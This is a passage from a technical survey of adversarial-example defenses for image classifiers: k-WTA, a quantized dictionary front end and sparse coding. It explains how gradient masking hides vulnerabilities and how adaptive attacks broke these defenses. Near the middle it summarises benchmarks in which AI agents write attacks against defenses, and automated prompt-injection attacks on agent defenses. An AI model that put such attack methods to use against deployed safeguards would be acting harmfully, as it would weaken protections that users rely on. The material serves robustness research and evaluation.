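A layer with two units shows how PGD gets stuck. Let $k = 1$, so only the larger unit passes on its value. On the clean image, unit A is at 1.00 and unit B is at 0.98. The next layer gives A a weight of +1 and B a weight of −1, and the network is correct if the result is positive. Suppose the attacker can move each unit by at most 0.015.

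| | Unit A | Unit B | Winner | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1.00 | 0.98 | A | +1.00 |
| Where PGD stops | 0.985 | 0.98 | A | +0.985 |
| Adversarial example | 0.985 | 0.995 | B | −0.995 |

B contributes nothing to the output on the clean image, so the gradient with respect to B is zero. PGD therefore lowers only A, to 0.985, the limit of the budget. A still wins by 0.005, so the answer stays correct. Raising B as well would have made the answer wrong.

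A random start can get around this by luck. If B starts above 0.985, lowering A is enough, and a uniform random start puts B there a third of the time. Restarts therefore help when one swap is enough to change the answer. If ten such pairs had to swap winners together, only about one start in 59,000 would succeed.

### Averaging over noise

An attacker can add random noise to both units before computing the gradient, with a standard deviation of 0.015, the same as the budget. In 83% of the draws A still wins, and the gradient is +1 for A and 0 for B. In the other 17% B wins, and the gradient is 0 for A and −1 for B. The average is +0.83 for A and −0.17 for B. To lower the output, the attacker moves each unit against the sign of its average gradient, A down and B up by 0.015 each, and reaches the adversarial example in one step.

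The noise has to be large enough to reach the jump. With a standard deviation of 0.001, B would almost never win, and the average would be the same useless gradient as before.

Tramèr and colleagues did this with pixels. At every step they made $M = 20{,}000$ noisy copies of the current image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, again equal to the budget. They used each noise pattern $\delta_j$ twice, once added and once subtracted. Apart from a constant factor, which does not affect the signs, their published formula is

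$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\left[\nabla L(x+\delta_j) + \nabla L(x-\delta_j)\right].$$

They ran the attack for 100 steps, using two million noisy copies of each image in total. Xiao and colleagues had themselves pointed out that an attacker can recover the gradient of a randomized defense by averaging over trials. k-WTA isn't randomized, but an attacker can still average over trials by adding random noise to the image.

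### Averaged gradients or differences in the loss?

The formula averages gradients, but the surrounding text describes something slightly different, a black-box attack that queries the network and estimates the slope from differences in the loss. The usual estimate of that kind is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\left[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. It needs no gradient. If the loss is higher with a noise pattern added than with it subtracted, the estimate moves toward that pattern.

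The two formulas agree on average for a smooth network but not for k-WTA, because an average of gradients includes the slope of every plateau but none of the jumps between them. In the two-unit example, differences in the output give slopes of about +25 for A and −24 for B, nearly all of which comes from the jump, while averaged gradients give +0.83 and −0.17. Averaging gradients left out a similar term in stochastic activation pruning, where the image affected the odds of each draw.

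Averaged gradients can even have the wrong sign. Suppose B's weight is +0.5 instead of −1, and the answer is correct only while the output stays above 0.7. If B wins, the output falls to about 0.5 and the answer flips, so the attacker should still raise B. But whenever B wins, raising it further increases the output, so the averaged gradient for B is positive, and an attacker following it would lower B. The slope from differences is −5.9, which has the correct sign.

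The same example shows how BPDA can fail. With the original weights, an attacker who used a ReLU on the backward pass would get gradients of +1 and −1 and succeed at once. With the changed weights, the gradients would be +1 and +0.5, so the attacker would lower B instead of raising it. A better stand-in would have to include the competition between units, for example by giving each unit a share of the win that grows smoothly with its value. Tramèr and colleagues leave finding a smooth approximation as an exercise for the reader. They also suggest making adversarial examples on a less sparse copy of the network, where the jumps are smaller, and transferring them to the sparse one.

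Each pair of copies gives only one difference in the loss, but the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components to estimate, one for each colour value. This is probably why the attack needed so many copies.

### From 50.7% to 0.16%

The attack reduced accuracy from the published 13.1% to 0% on the network trained on clean images, and from 50.7% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

The second result shows that k-WTA removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. In the designers' own tests, it had appeared to add about seven points to adversarial training. Thermometer encoding had also weakened adversarial training, though less severely.

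Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in several of their case studies and attribute it to training with attacks that do not reliably find adversarial examples. In the two-unit example, unless PGD happens to start in the right place, it produces the training point (0.985, 0.98), which the network already classifies correctly, so the network is never trained on (0.985, 0.995). A k-WTA network trained with the noise-averaging attack might be more robust, but the attack uses two million copies of each image, which is too much computation for training.

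Before publication, Tramèr's group contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered to share code or adversarial examples. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked. The remaining group, which the paper does not name, did not reply. Xiao and colleagues do not appear to have published a response.

### AutoAttack, without any knowledge of k-WTA

A second test came in the same year from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They wanted a minimum test that anyone could run on a new defense without tuning, and they applied it to about 50 networks. One was an adversarially trained k-WTA network for CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031:

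| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change | 79.28% |
| Automatic PGD, standard loss | 39.99% |
| Automatic PGD, targeted, rescaled loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, no gradient | 20.44% |
| All four, counting any success | 18.50% |

Croce and Hein give 52.4% as the previously reported robust accuracy, slightly more than the 50.7% in the designers' summary. Measured from either figure, a standard attack suite with no adaptation to k-WTA lowered robust accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

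FAB found no adversarial examples because, like DeepFool, it relies on a linear approximation, which fails when the function has jumps. Automatic PGD did better than the designers' PGD, which had left accuracy at 51.4%. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves them and returns to the best image found so far. These features should help on a jagged loss.

The most effective attack was Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradient, run with up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein tested 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 networks under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and k-WTA was the only one on which Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, Square Attack left 53.10% accuracy and the full suite left 44.04%.

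AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50%, while the custom attack reduced it to 0.16%. Someone who used only AutoAttack would have concluded that k-WTA made adversarial training much less effective, but not that k-WTA had undone its effect.

### Hidden or fewer?

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for adversarial examples against k-WTA by brute force. Searching all 3,072 dimensions around an image is infeasible, so they searched slices of one to six dimensions. Within each slice they tested every point on a regular grid up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 from the image. The grid had 1,001 points in one dimension and nine points per axis in six dimensions, for a total of up to about 530,000. They then ran random sampling and PGD in the same slices.

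For each method they report its share of the images that at least one method showed to be vulnerable:

| Search method | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random sampling | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, one run | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 runs | 100% | 91% |

On the undefended network, ten runs of PGD found every vulnerable image. On k-WTA, a single run missed more than a third of the vulnerable images. In six dimensions, even 20 runs found only 83% of them, while the grid search found them all. More runs could improve PGD's results, but the full image space has far more directions that PGD could miss.

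Lucas and colleagues conclude that k-WTA makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients, but not less common. The table supports the first claim, but it can't show which network has more vulnerable images, because each column is relative to the vulnerable images of its own network. The 0% and 0.16% results from the 2020 attack are the evidence that k-WTA does not remove adversarial examples.

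### A test that would have caught it early

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, asked whether the designers of a defense could detect such problems automatically. In the k-WTA evaluation, they identified both the unstable loss and a fault in the attack software. They found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last image of a run even if an earlier one had already fooled the network. This rarely matters when the loss is smooth, but when it fluctuates, an attack can find an adversarial example at step 23, lose it by step 40 and be counted as a failure.

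Pintor and colleagues' check for an unstable loss takes little compute. It samples 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 of an image, less than a thousandth of the length of a full CIFAR-10 perturbation, and measures how much the loss changes on average. A change of 10% or more sets off a warning. As a remedy, they recommend averaging over noisy copies of the input, as Tramèr's group had done. They add that a better attack may still break a defense that sets off none of their warnings.

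### Black-box attacks that learn from the defense

Xiao and colleagues had also claimed an advantage under transfer attacks, especially without adversarial training. *Beware the Black-Box* tested that claim with a stronger attacker, who can query the defended network and has some or all of its training images. Using the substitute method of Papernot and colleagues, the attacker trains a small ReLU network on these images with the defended network's labels. In each of four rounds, the attacker alters copies of the images in directions the small network is sensitive to, adds them to the small network's training set, and queries the defended network for their labels.

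The study used ResNet-56 networks without adversarial training. Under an iterated sign-gradient attack with momentum, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Share of training images the attacker holds | No defense | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

k-WTA did worse than no defense at every strength. The study attributes this to its lower accuracy on clean images, which was about five points below the undefended network's and which the study traces to a difference in software. That can hardly explain gaps of 24 to 26 points. The figures also seem to count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, since weak attacks left up to 99% accuracy on a network that gets 93% of clean images right.

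More likely, the small network learned the broad trend of k-WTA's outputs without the jumps. Its gradient would then be a smoothed version of the gradient that k-WTA hides, obtained by training instead of by adding noise. This would explain why the attack works on k-WTA, but not why it works better there than on an ordinary network. Perhaps the jumps do make k-WTA less robust, as Tramèr's group suspected.

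On Fashion-MNIST, the two networks were closer against the strongest attacker, at 11.1% with no defense and 6.3% with k-WTA. On CIFAR-10, they were almost identical, at 38.4% and 38.5%, when the attacker could not query the defense and trained the small network on the original labels. In the designers' transfer tests, k-WTA had been more than 40 points ahead of ReLU. The studies used different networks, but k-WTA's large advantage did not carry over to attacks from a new source.

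### Can the breaking of defenses be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen attacks that no single strategy would have broken all the defenses, so adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the specific defense. The k-WTA results partly support this. AutoAttack caused most of the drop in accuracy automatically, but the rest came from attacks designed by people who had looked at a plot of the loss.

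Later tools automated more of the routine work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to choose which of AutoAttack's components to combine. Such a program can only select from existing attacks, whereas an AI agent might read a defense's code and write a new attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* measured this in March 2025. Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the 2020 attacks, helped create it. It contains 51 implementations of defenses in their original research code and 24 more that were rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions of the images. A defense counts as broken if accuracy falls below half its value on clean images. The attack on k-WTA went much further, reducing accuracy to 0.16%.

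The best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defenses, or 21%. On the exercises, an agent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and broke 18 of 24, or 75%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. The benchmark split each attack into four stages, which show where the best agent on real code got stuck:

| Stage | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly on an image | 31 |
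| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterated attack work | 11 |

Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an outdated version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. The last stages failed because the agents never correctly identified a fix when a defense's gradient did not lead to adversarial examples, which is the problem relevant to k-WTA. Giving them an existing paper on how to break the defense did not raise the success rate much.

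These results come from models from early 2025. AI agents have become far better at programming and research since then, so the 21% figure is a poor guide to what a current agent could do with k-WTA. Even in 2025, agents could break some published defenses on their own for a few dollars each, so the 2020 statement already needed qualifying.

More recent work has concentrated on defenses for language models, which don't involve sparsity but also need to be tested with adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used human attackers and several algorithms, some based on language models, to fully or substantially break 12 well-known defenses. It found that evaluations of language-model defenses often reuse generic attacks without adapting them to the defense, and judged these evaluations worse than those of image defenses a decade earlier.

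*AutoDojo* (2026) automated the process of adapting prompt injection attacks to defenses. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Five defenses had kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The automated attack succeeded against all of them except Progent, one of several defenses that restrict what the agent may do.

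The result may depend on the model under attack. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defense for agents, tried the same automated attack with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it did little better than the original attacks. The paper left this setting out of its reported stress tests because such a small gain made it a weak test of a defense.

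## A learned dictionary with quantized codes

k-WTA passes on the full values of its winners, including anything an attacker has added to them. The earlier wavelet filter from Madhow's group at Santa Barbara had the same weakness. In 2020 and 2021 the group presented a front end that keeps only the sign of each surviving coefficient, so small additions to a large coefficient disappear. It uses patterns learned from photographs instead of wavelets, and the group trained it on clean images only.

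### From clusters to a dictionary

The idea of keeping only signs came from the group's polarizing front end. A filter with weights $w$ responds to an image $x$ with the number $w^\top x$, and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can shift that number by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. In the ideal case, the responses to clean images form clusters more than $2\epsilon\|w\|_1$ apart. Rounding each response to its cluster then removes the perturbation completely, as Bakiskan (2022) proves in *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a dissertation that covers all these designs.

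The group trained filters to push their responses into three such clusters, but the responses to real images did not separate cleanly. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the defense had 70.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 86.7% for adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.1, the figures were 44.5% and 74.1%. On CIFAR-10, most responses stayed in what Bakiskan calls the danger zone, where they are close enough to a rounding threshold for a perturbation to push them across.

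The group then turned to dictionaries. A dictionary is a set of patterns, called atoms, whose weighted sum approximates an input. It is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the input has values. For a typical image patch, the responses of an ordinary network's first layer cluster around zero, but some atoms of an overcomplete dictionary respond strongly, which makes their responses easier to keep away from a threshold.

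### Encoding a patch

The front end cuts a CIFAR-10 image into overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels, moving two pixels at a time, which gives 225 patches of 48 colour values each. The dictionary has 500 atoms, about ten times as many as there are values in a patch. To learn them, the group took patches $p_1, p_2, \dots$ from clean training images and minimised

$$\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|p_i - D\alpha_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\alpha_i\|_1\right),$$

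where the columns of $D$ are the atoms, each of length 1, and $\alpha_i$ holds the weights that rebuild patch $i$. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large weights, which drives most of them to zero. The algorithm alternates between improving the weights and improving the atoms. It uses no labels, so nothing in the dictionary depends on the classification task.

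Once the dictionary is fixed, the front end no longer looks for the best sparse weights, which would take an iterative search. It simply projects each patch onto every atom, giving the coefficients $c_l = d_l^\top p$. It keeps the $T$ coefficients with the largest absolute values and turns each of those into

$$\hat c_l = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(c_l)\,\|d_l\|_1 & \text{if } |c_l| \ge \beta\,\epsilon\,\|d_l\|_1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

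with $\beta = 3$. The factor $\|d_l\|_1$ is a constant for each atom, so a surviving coefficient carries no information beyond its sign. In the 2021 version $T$ is 15, and the code for a whole image has at most 3,375 non-zero entries out of 112,500.

A small convolutional network, the decoder, turns this code into an array the size of the original image. A standard ResNet-32 then classifies the array, which doesn't have to look like the image. The group trained the decoder and the classifier together on the labels of clean images.

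### What the threshold guarantees

The threshold comes from the same bound as before, under which a perturbation can shift a coefficient by at most $\epsilon\|d_l\|_1$. Take an atom with an $\ell_1$ norm of 5 and a budget of 8/255. The largest possible shift is 0.157 and the threshold is three times that, or 0.471. As long as the coefficient stays among the top $T$, the attacker has these options:

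| Clean coefficient | Range the attacker can reach | Code on the clean image | Code under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.56 | 0 | 0 or +5 |
| 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.71 | +5 | 0 or +5 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 to 1.06 | +5 | +5 |

Flipping a sign would take a shift six times as large as the attacker can produce. In the last row, the wavelet filter would have let through the change from 0.90 to 0.74, while this front end still outputs +5.

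The middle rows are again the vulnerable ones. They cover coefficients between 0.31 and 0.63, and a higher $\beta$ would shift this range without narrowing it. A higher threshold would also remove more of the image. For an atom whose entries sum to zero, the threshold at $\beta = 3$ is already 19% of the largest coefficient that pixels between 0 and 1 can produce, so the code may retain little of smooth areas such as sky.

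The threshold also gives no protection against changes in the ranking. Suppose the fifteenth-largest coefficient is 0.90 and the sixteenth is 0.85, both on atoms with an $\ell_1$ norm of 5. Lowering the first by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.03 swaps them, although neither comes near the threshold and each shift is a fifth of the maximum. The code then loses one atom's +5 and gains another's, much as in k-WTA. With 500 coefficients computed from 48 values, many will be close in size.

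The attacker is also constrained, because the atoms share pixels. Shifting one coefficient by its maximum determines the direction in which every pixel in the patch must change, and most pixels belong to four patches. So the attacker cannot make every useful change at once, but nobody has proved a limit on how many are possible or how much they can reduce accuracy.

### Results with 15 coefficients per patch

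The 2021 paper by Bakiskan and colleagues describes the front end as a general-purpose defense and tests it under three norms. These are the results on CIFAR-10, as Bakiskan reports them, with 40 steps and 100 restarts for every attack:

| Attack and budget | No defense | Adversarial training | TRADES | Front end, T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66% | 79.41% | 75.17% | 85.45% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.00% | 43.27% | 45.79% | 37.33% |
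| ℓ∞, 8/255, Carlini–Wagner loss | 0.00% | 42.03% | 42.87% | 37.35% |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 0.00% | 52.09% | 51.35% | 60.47% |
| ℓ1, 30 | 0.00% | 19.98% | 21.15% | 47.13% |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget used to set the threshold, the front end is about five points less accurate than adversarial training when each defense is tested against its worst attack. It is more accurate by six points on clean images, eight under $\ell_2$ attacks, and 27 under $\ell_1$ attacks.

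Both adversarially trained networks were trained only against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, so the last two rows compare the front end with defenses built for a different attack. A network trained against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ perturbations would have been a harder test, but the table doesn't include one. The front end was also designed for $\ell_\infty$, however, and Bakiskan suggests that it still has an advantage because any perturbation can only switch entries of the code on or off, whichever norm limits it.

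The sizes of the budgets probably matter as well. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.6 or an $\ell_1$ budget of 30, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about a third of 8/255, so each coefficient can shift by only a third as much as under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. An attacker who concentrates the change can shift some coefficients much further, perhaps enough to flip their signs, but only in a few of the 225 patches.

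### The 2020 version and the attack that beat the white-box attack

The earlier design, from *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020), dropped coefficients at random, both in training and at test time. It kept the top 50 coefficients of each patch and then dropped each of these with a probability of 95%, which left two or three on average. It averaged the classifier's output over ten random draws. Bakiskan and colleagues had a partly biological motive, since nerve cells are noisy and inhibit their neighbours. They also hoped that a coefficient the attacker had pushed into the top 50 would usually be dropped.

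Their white-box attack used BPDA for the step that reduces coefficients to signs, and averaged gradients over 40 draws. The defense kept 61.28% accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, far more than adversarial training achieves. But accuracy fell to 57.76% on adversarial images made for an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, ignoring the front end. This black-box attack was stronger than the white-box one, which is a sign of gradient masking.

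The designers then found a much stronger attack. They built a second network with the same dictionary, trained its decoder to reproduce the original image, and trained a classifier on the reproductions. Because the reproductions are close to the originals, an attacker can treat this network's whole front end as the identity on the backward pass. The same shortcut fails against the real defense, leaving 79.48% accuracy, because the real decoder doesn't reproduce the image. But adversarial images made on the second network reduced the real one's accuracy to 39.53%. The three adversarially trained networks in the comparison had between 42% and 46% accuracy.

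Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that an attack succeeds only to the extent that it changes which coefficients are in the top 50, and that a decoder trained to reproduce the image guides the attacker better in making those changes. The share of patches with corrupted codes was indeed higher under the transfer attack.

The same attack reveals more when applied to versions of the defense with one part missing, each retrained from scratch:

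| Version | Clean | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, T = 50, 95% dropped | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| No threshold or signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| No random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| No top-T selection | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |
| T = 1, no random dropping | 81.48% | 65.82% | 39.42% |

The threshold and signs add 23 points under the white-box attack, but less than two when measured by whichever attack did more damage. This step has the clearest theoretical argument behind it, yet it seems mostly to have weakened the white-box attack. Random dropping did not matter much either, since a deterministic version with a single coefficient per patch did as well as the complete design under the transfer attack.

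The top-$T$ selection made the largest difference: removing it lowered worst-case accuracy by 16 points. Clean accuracy also fell, by 14 points, but the network kept only 36% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 49% with the selection. This is the best evidence in the paper that sparsity itself helped. The designers also tested a network that kept 50 of 500 channels in an internal layer and learned its filters through ordinary supervised training. It was 91.33% accurate on clean images but 0.06% accurate under the white-box attack, so keeping only the largest values is not enough without the rest of the design.

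On Imagenette, ten classes of larger photographs from ImageNet, the front end kept 65.45% accuracy under the transfer attack at 8/255, higher than the 53.32% for adversarial training and 59.46% for TRADES. Bakiskan thinks Imagenette patches are less varied because each covers a smaller part of the image, so the dictionary represents them better. The designers also point out that the small training set of 9,469 images may have hurt adversarial training. They attacked the adversarially trained networks with a single run of 20 steps, so the figures for those networks may be too high as well.

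Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues published the work in 2021 as *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. They saw the transfer attack's success as a reason for more research on adaptive attacks against new defenses.

### The attacks on the deterministic version

The version with $T = 15$ dropped the randomness, which removed one obstacle for the attacker, but the quantized code remained another. Because the code can take only a finite number of values, the network's output is constant except at jumps. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, whereas a k-WTA network has a nonzero gradient between its jumps. A gradient-based attack on the quantized network depends entirely on the substitute the attacker chooses for the true gradient.

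For the threshold and signs, Bakiskan and colleagues used a smooth function that replaces each jump with a ramp:

$$g(c) = \frac{\|d_l\|_1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{c - \beta\epsilon\|d_l\|_1}{s}\right) + \tanh\!\left(\frac{c + \beta\epsilon\|d_l\|_1}{s}\right)\right],$$

where $s$ sets how gentle the ramps are. They also tried the identity as a stand-in, but the resulting attack was weaker.

The top-$T$ selection also needed a stand-in for its derivative, which is zero for every coefficient outside the top 15, the same problem that stopped PGD in the two-unit k-WTA example. The designers let the gradient through the top 30 coefficients, twice as many as the front end keeps. From this gradient, the attacker can tell which of the 15 strongest excluded coefficients would do damage if they were selected, but not which selected coefficients they would displace or how losing those would change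 the output.

They also averaged gradients over many points near the image at each step, which made little difference. Averaging worked in the attack on k-WTA, but its failure here is limited evidence of robustness because it can only smooth the gradients that the stand-in supplies. If the stand-in gets the effect of a swap wrong, the average will be wrong too. Measuring differences in the loss between noisy copies of the image would avoid the stand-in.

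This serious attempt to break the defense lowered accuracy much further than the 2020 white-box attack had. The earlier attack left 65.82% accuracy on the deterministic version with $T = 1$ and 76.61% on the one with $T = 50$, while the improved attack left 37.33% at $T = 15$. The networks are not identical, but most of the gap of about 30 points or more must come from the better attack. The front end has at least survived the kind of attack that broke thermometer encoding.

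### Signs that the attacks were still incomplete

The strongest settings all used 100 random restarts, and going from 10 to 100 had a large effect. A single run of 1,000 smaller steps was weaker than the baseline of 40 steps with ten restarts. The wavelet front end had shown the same pattern. Individual runs seem to get stuck, and success depends on starting in a favourable place, so more restarts, or a better way of getting unstuck, could well lower the figure again. For comparison, the figure for the adversarially trained network was 42.05% with 100 steps and 50 restarts, and 42.03% with 40 steps and 100 restarts.

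The designers also ran two black-box attacks. HopSkipJumpAttack, a later name for Boundary Attack++, uses only the predicted label and looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. It needed far larger perturbations than the white-box attack. Black-box attacks normally need larger perturbations than white-box ones, so this isn't evidence of masking. But the result gives little reassurance, because an attack that missed adversarial examples the white-box attack had found was unlikely to find any that the white-box attack missed.

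The other attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time very slightly and comparing the scores. Because the codes are quantized, such a small change usually leaves the scores exactly the same. As with k-WTA, this kind of attack needs steps large enough to reach the next jump in the scores.

The most important omission from the results for $T = 15$ is the 2020 transfer attack. It was the strongest attack against the complete earlier design, and it outperformed the white-box attack by the widest margin on the version without random dropping, the closest relative of the 2021 design. The improved white-box attack may have made it redundant, since both now leave accuracies in the thirties. But attacks that work in different ways often succeed on different images, so counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds could lower the 37.33% accuracy noticeably.

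One check supported the defense. Accuracy fell to zero as the designers increased the $\ell_\infty$ budget, which is what should happen when an attack works. This rules out the worst kind of gradient masking, but the accuracy measured at 8/255 could still be an overestimate.

### No outside attack, and the group's next design

No independent attack on the dictionary front end appears to have been published as of December 2026, and *AutoAdvExBench* does not cover it. The group released its code and attack library, so the defense should not be difficult to test. An outside evaluation could start with the transfer attack on the $T = 15$ version, then try Square Attack and a gradient estimated from differences in the loss. Until then, 37.33% is the designers' own upper bound, and it is already lower than what adversarial training achieves. Bakiskan concludes that the defenses in the dissertation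 approach but do not exceed the robustness of adversarial training.

The group next applied sparsity inside the network. In *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022) changed the first six blocks of a VGG-16 classifier. An extra training term in each block rewards the strongest 10% of activations at each position in the image and penalises the rest. Each block also divides its activations by an average over the filters, so that strong ones suppress weak ones, and then sets all but the top 20% to zero. As before, they trained on clean images only.

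This time the group ran AutoAttack. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, accuracy was 21.5%, compared with 10.4% for an unmodified network. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.3%. Gradient-free attacks did no better than gradient-based ones, so Cekic and colleagues concluded that the gain was not due to gradient masking. Without the thresholding step, accuracy under attack was only 3.7%, so sparsity did contribute, though the gain over the unmodified network is small. The accuracy reported for the dictionary front end is much higher, at four times the budget. Quantized codes may be that much better, or AutoAttack may succeed where the earlier attacks failed. The group has not published an AutoAttack result for the dictionary that would show which explanation is right.

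## Sparse coding by competition between features, and what can be proved for it

The dictionary front end learned its atoms by sparse coding but encoded each patch in a single pass, projecting it onto every atom and keeping the largest projections. If two atoms look alike, a pattern that matches one also gives a large projection on the other, and the front end may keep both. Full sparse coding makes the atoms compete to represent the image, so the better match suppresses the other. This takes many iterations per image, but it removes interference between features. One classifier of this kind also comes with a proof that no perturbation below a computable size can change its prediction.

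### Subtracting what other atoms explain

Let the dictionary $D$ have $p$ atoms $d_1, \dots, d_p$, each of length 1. For an image $x$, sparse coding looks for the coefficients $z$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The front end used this objective only to learn its dictionary. Here the network solves it again for every image it classifies. A common method is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which starts with all coefficients at zero. With a step size of 1, each iteration replaces every coefficient by

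$$z_j \leftarrow h_\lambda\Big(d_j^\top x - \sum_{i \neq j} (d_j^\top d_i)\, z_i\Big),$$

where $h_\lambda$ moves a number toward zero by $\lambda$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The first term is the ordinary projection. The sum is the part of that projection that the other active atoms already explain. *SC-VAE* (2023), an image model built on a learned version of ISTA, calls the matrix that performs this subtraction the mutual inhibition matrix. Large dictionaries need smaller steps to converge, but the subtraction works the same way.

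The numbers $d_j^\top d_i$ are the off-diagonal entries of the dictionary's Gram matrix, $D^\top D$, and are also the overlaps that cause interference in superposition. If the image is a weighted sum of atoms, its projection onto one atom is that atom's true activation plus interference from the others. The subtraction cancels all of this interference when the current coefficients equal the true activations.

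Take two atoms that overlap by 0.5, an image that consists of the first atom alone, and $\lambda = 0.1$:

| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Iteration 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Iteration 2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Iteration 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Iteration 4 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Iteration 5 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the second iteration, competition subtracts $0.5 \times 0.40$ from atom 1 and $0.5 \times 0.90$ from atom 2, which is enough to switch atom 2 off. The values oscillate before settling at 0.90 for atom 1 and 0 for atom 2. The penalty leaves atom 1 slightly below its true activation. A single pass that kept both projections would have assigned half strength to the absent feature.

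The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) reaches the same kind of solution with units modelled on nerve cells. Each unit has an internal state, which is charged by the input's projection onto the unit's feature and leaks away over time. Once the state passes a threshold, the unit becomes active and inhibits the others in proportion to how much their features overlap with its own.

With this competition, the code changes continuously with the image, whereas the output of k-WTA can jump. A coefficient is zero at the point where it enters or leaves the code, and between these points the code is a linear function of the image. Gradient attacks should therefore be easier here than against k-WTA, provided the attacker can differentiate through the solver.

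### The price of removing interference

The subtraction can amplify small changes in the image when similar atoms are active together. Suppose two active atoms overlap by 0.9. Their difference $d_1 - d_2$ has a length of only 0.45 because most of each atom cancels. If an attacker changes the image by 0.1 in that direction, each projection moves by about 0.02, but the two coefficients move by 0.22, one up and one down. Reproducing a small change in the image from two nearly identical atoms takes coefficient changes that large. In the worst case, the code moves $1/\sqrt{1-0.9}$, or about 3.2, times as far as the image. At an overlap of 0.99, the factor is 10.

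Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, found that sparse codes are sensitive to such distortions and traced this to combinations of active atoms that nearly cancel. A nearest-neighbour classifier did worse on sparse codes than on the original images. With enough labelled examples, a linear classifier did better on sparse codes than on the images, but no better than on the output of a random feedforward network. Luther and Seung regard the sensitivity as a basic property of sparse codes. They studied image distortions rather than attacks, but a code that ordinary distortions can disturb is a poor basis for a defense.

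### The encoder gap

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, worked out when a sparse code is stable. Their classifier finds the code that exactly minimizes the objective above, then scores each class with a linear function of that code. They trained the dictionary and the class weights together on labelled images.

At the minimum, the code leaves a residual $r = x - Dz$. Every active atom then satisfies $|d_i^\top r| = \lambda$, and every inactive atom satisfies $|d_i^\top r| \le \lambda$. An inactive atom can enter the code only if its correlation with the residual reaches $\lambda$, so the difference

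$$\lambda - |d_i^\top r|$$

is the room it has left. Sort these differences for all $p$ atoms from smallest to largest. The encoder gap $\tau_s(x)$ is number $s+1$ on the list, so all but $s$ atoms have at least that much room. In the two-atom example the residual is $0.1\,d_1$, the differences are 0 and 0.05, and $\tau_1$ is 0.05.

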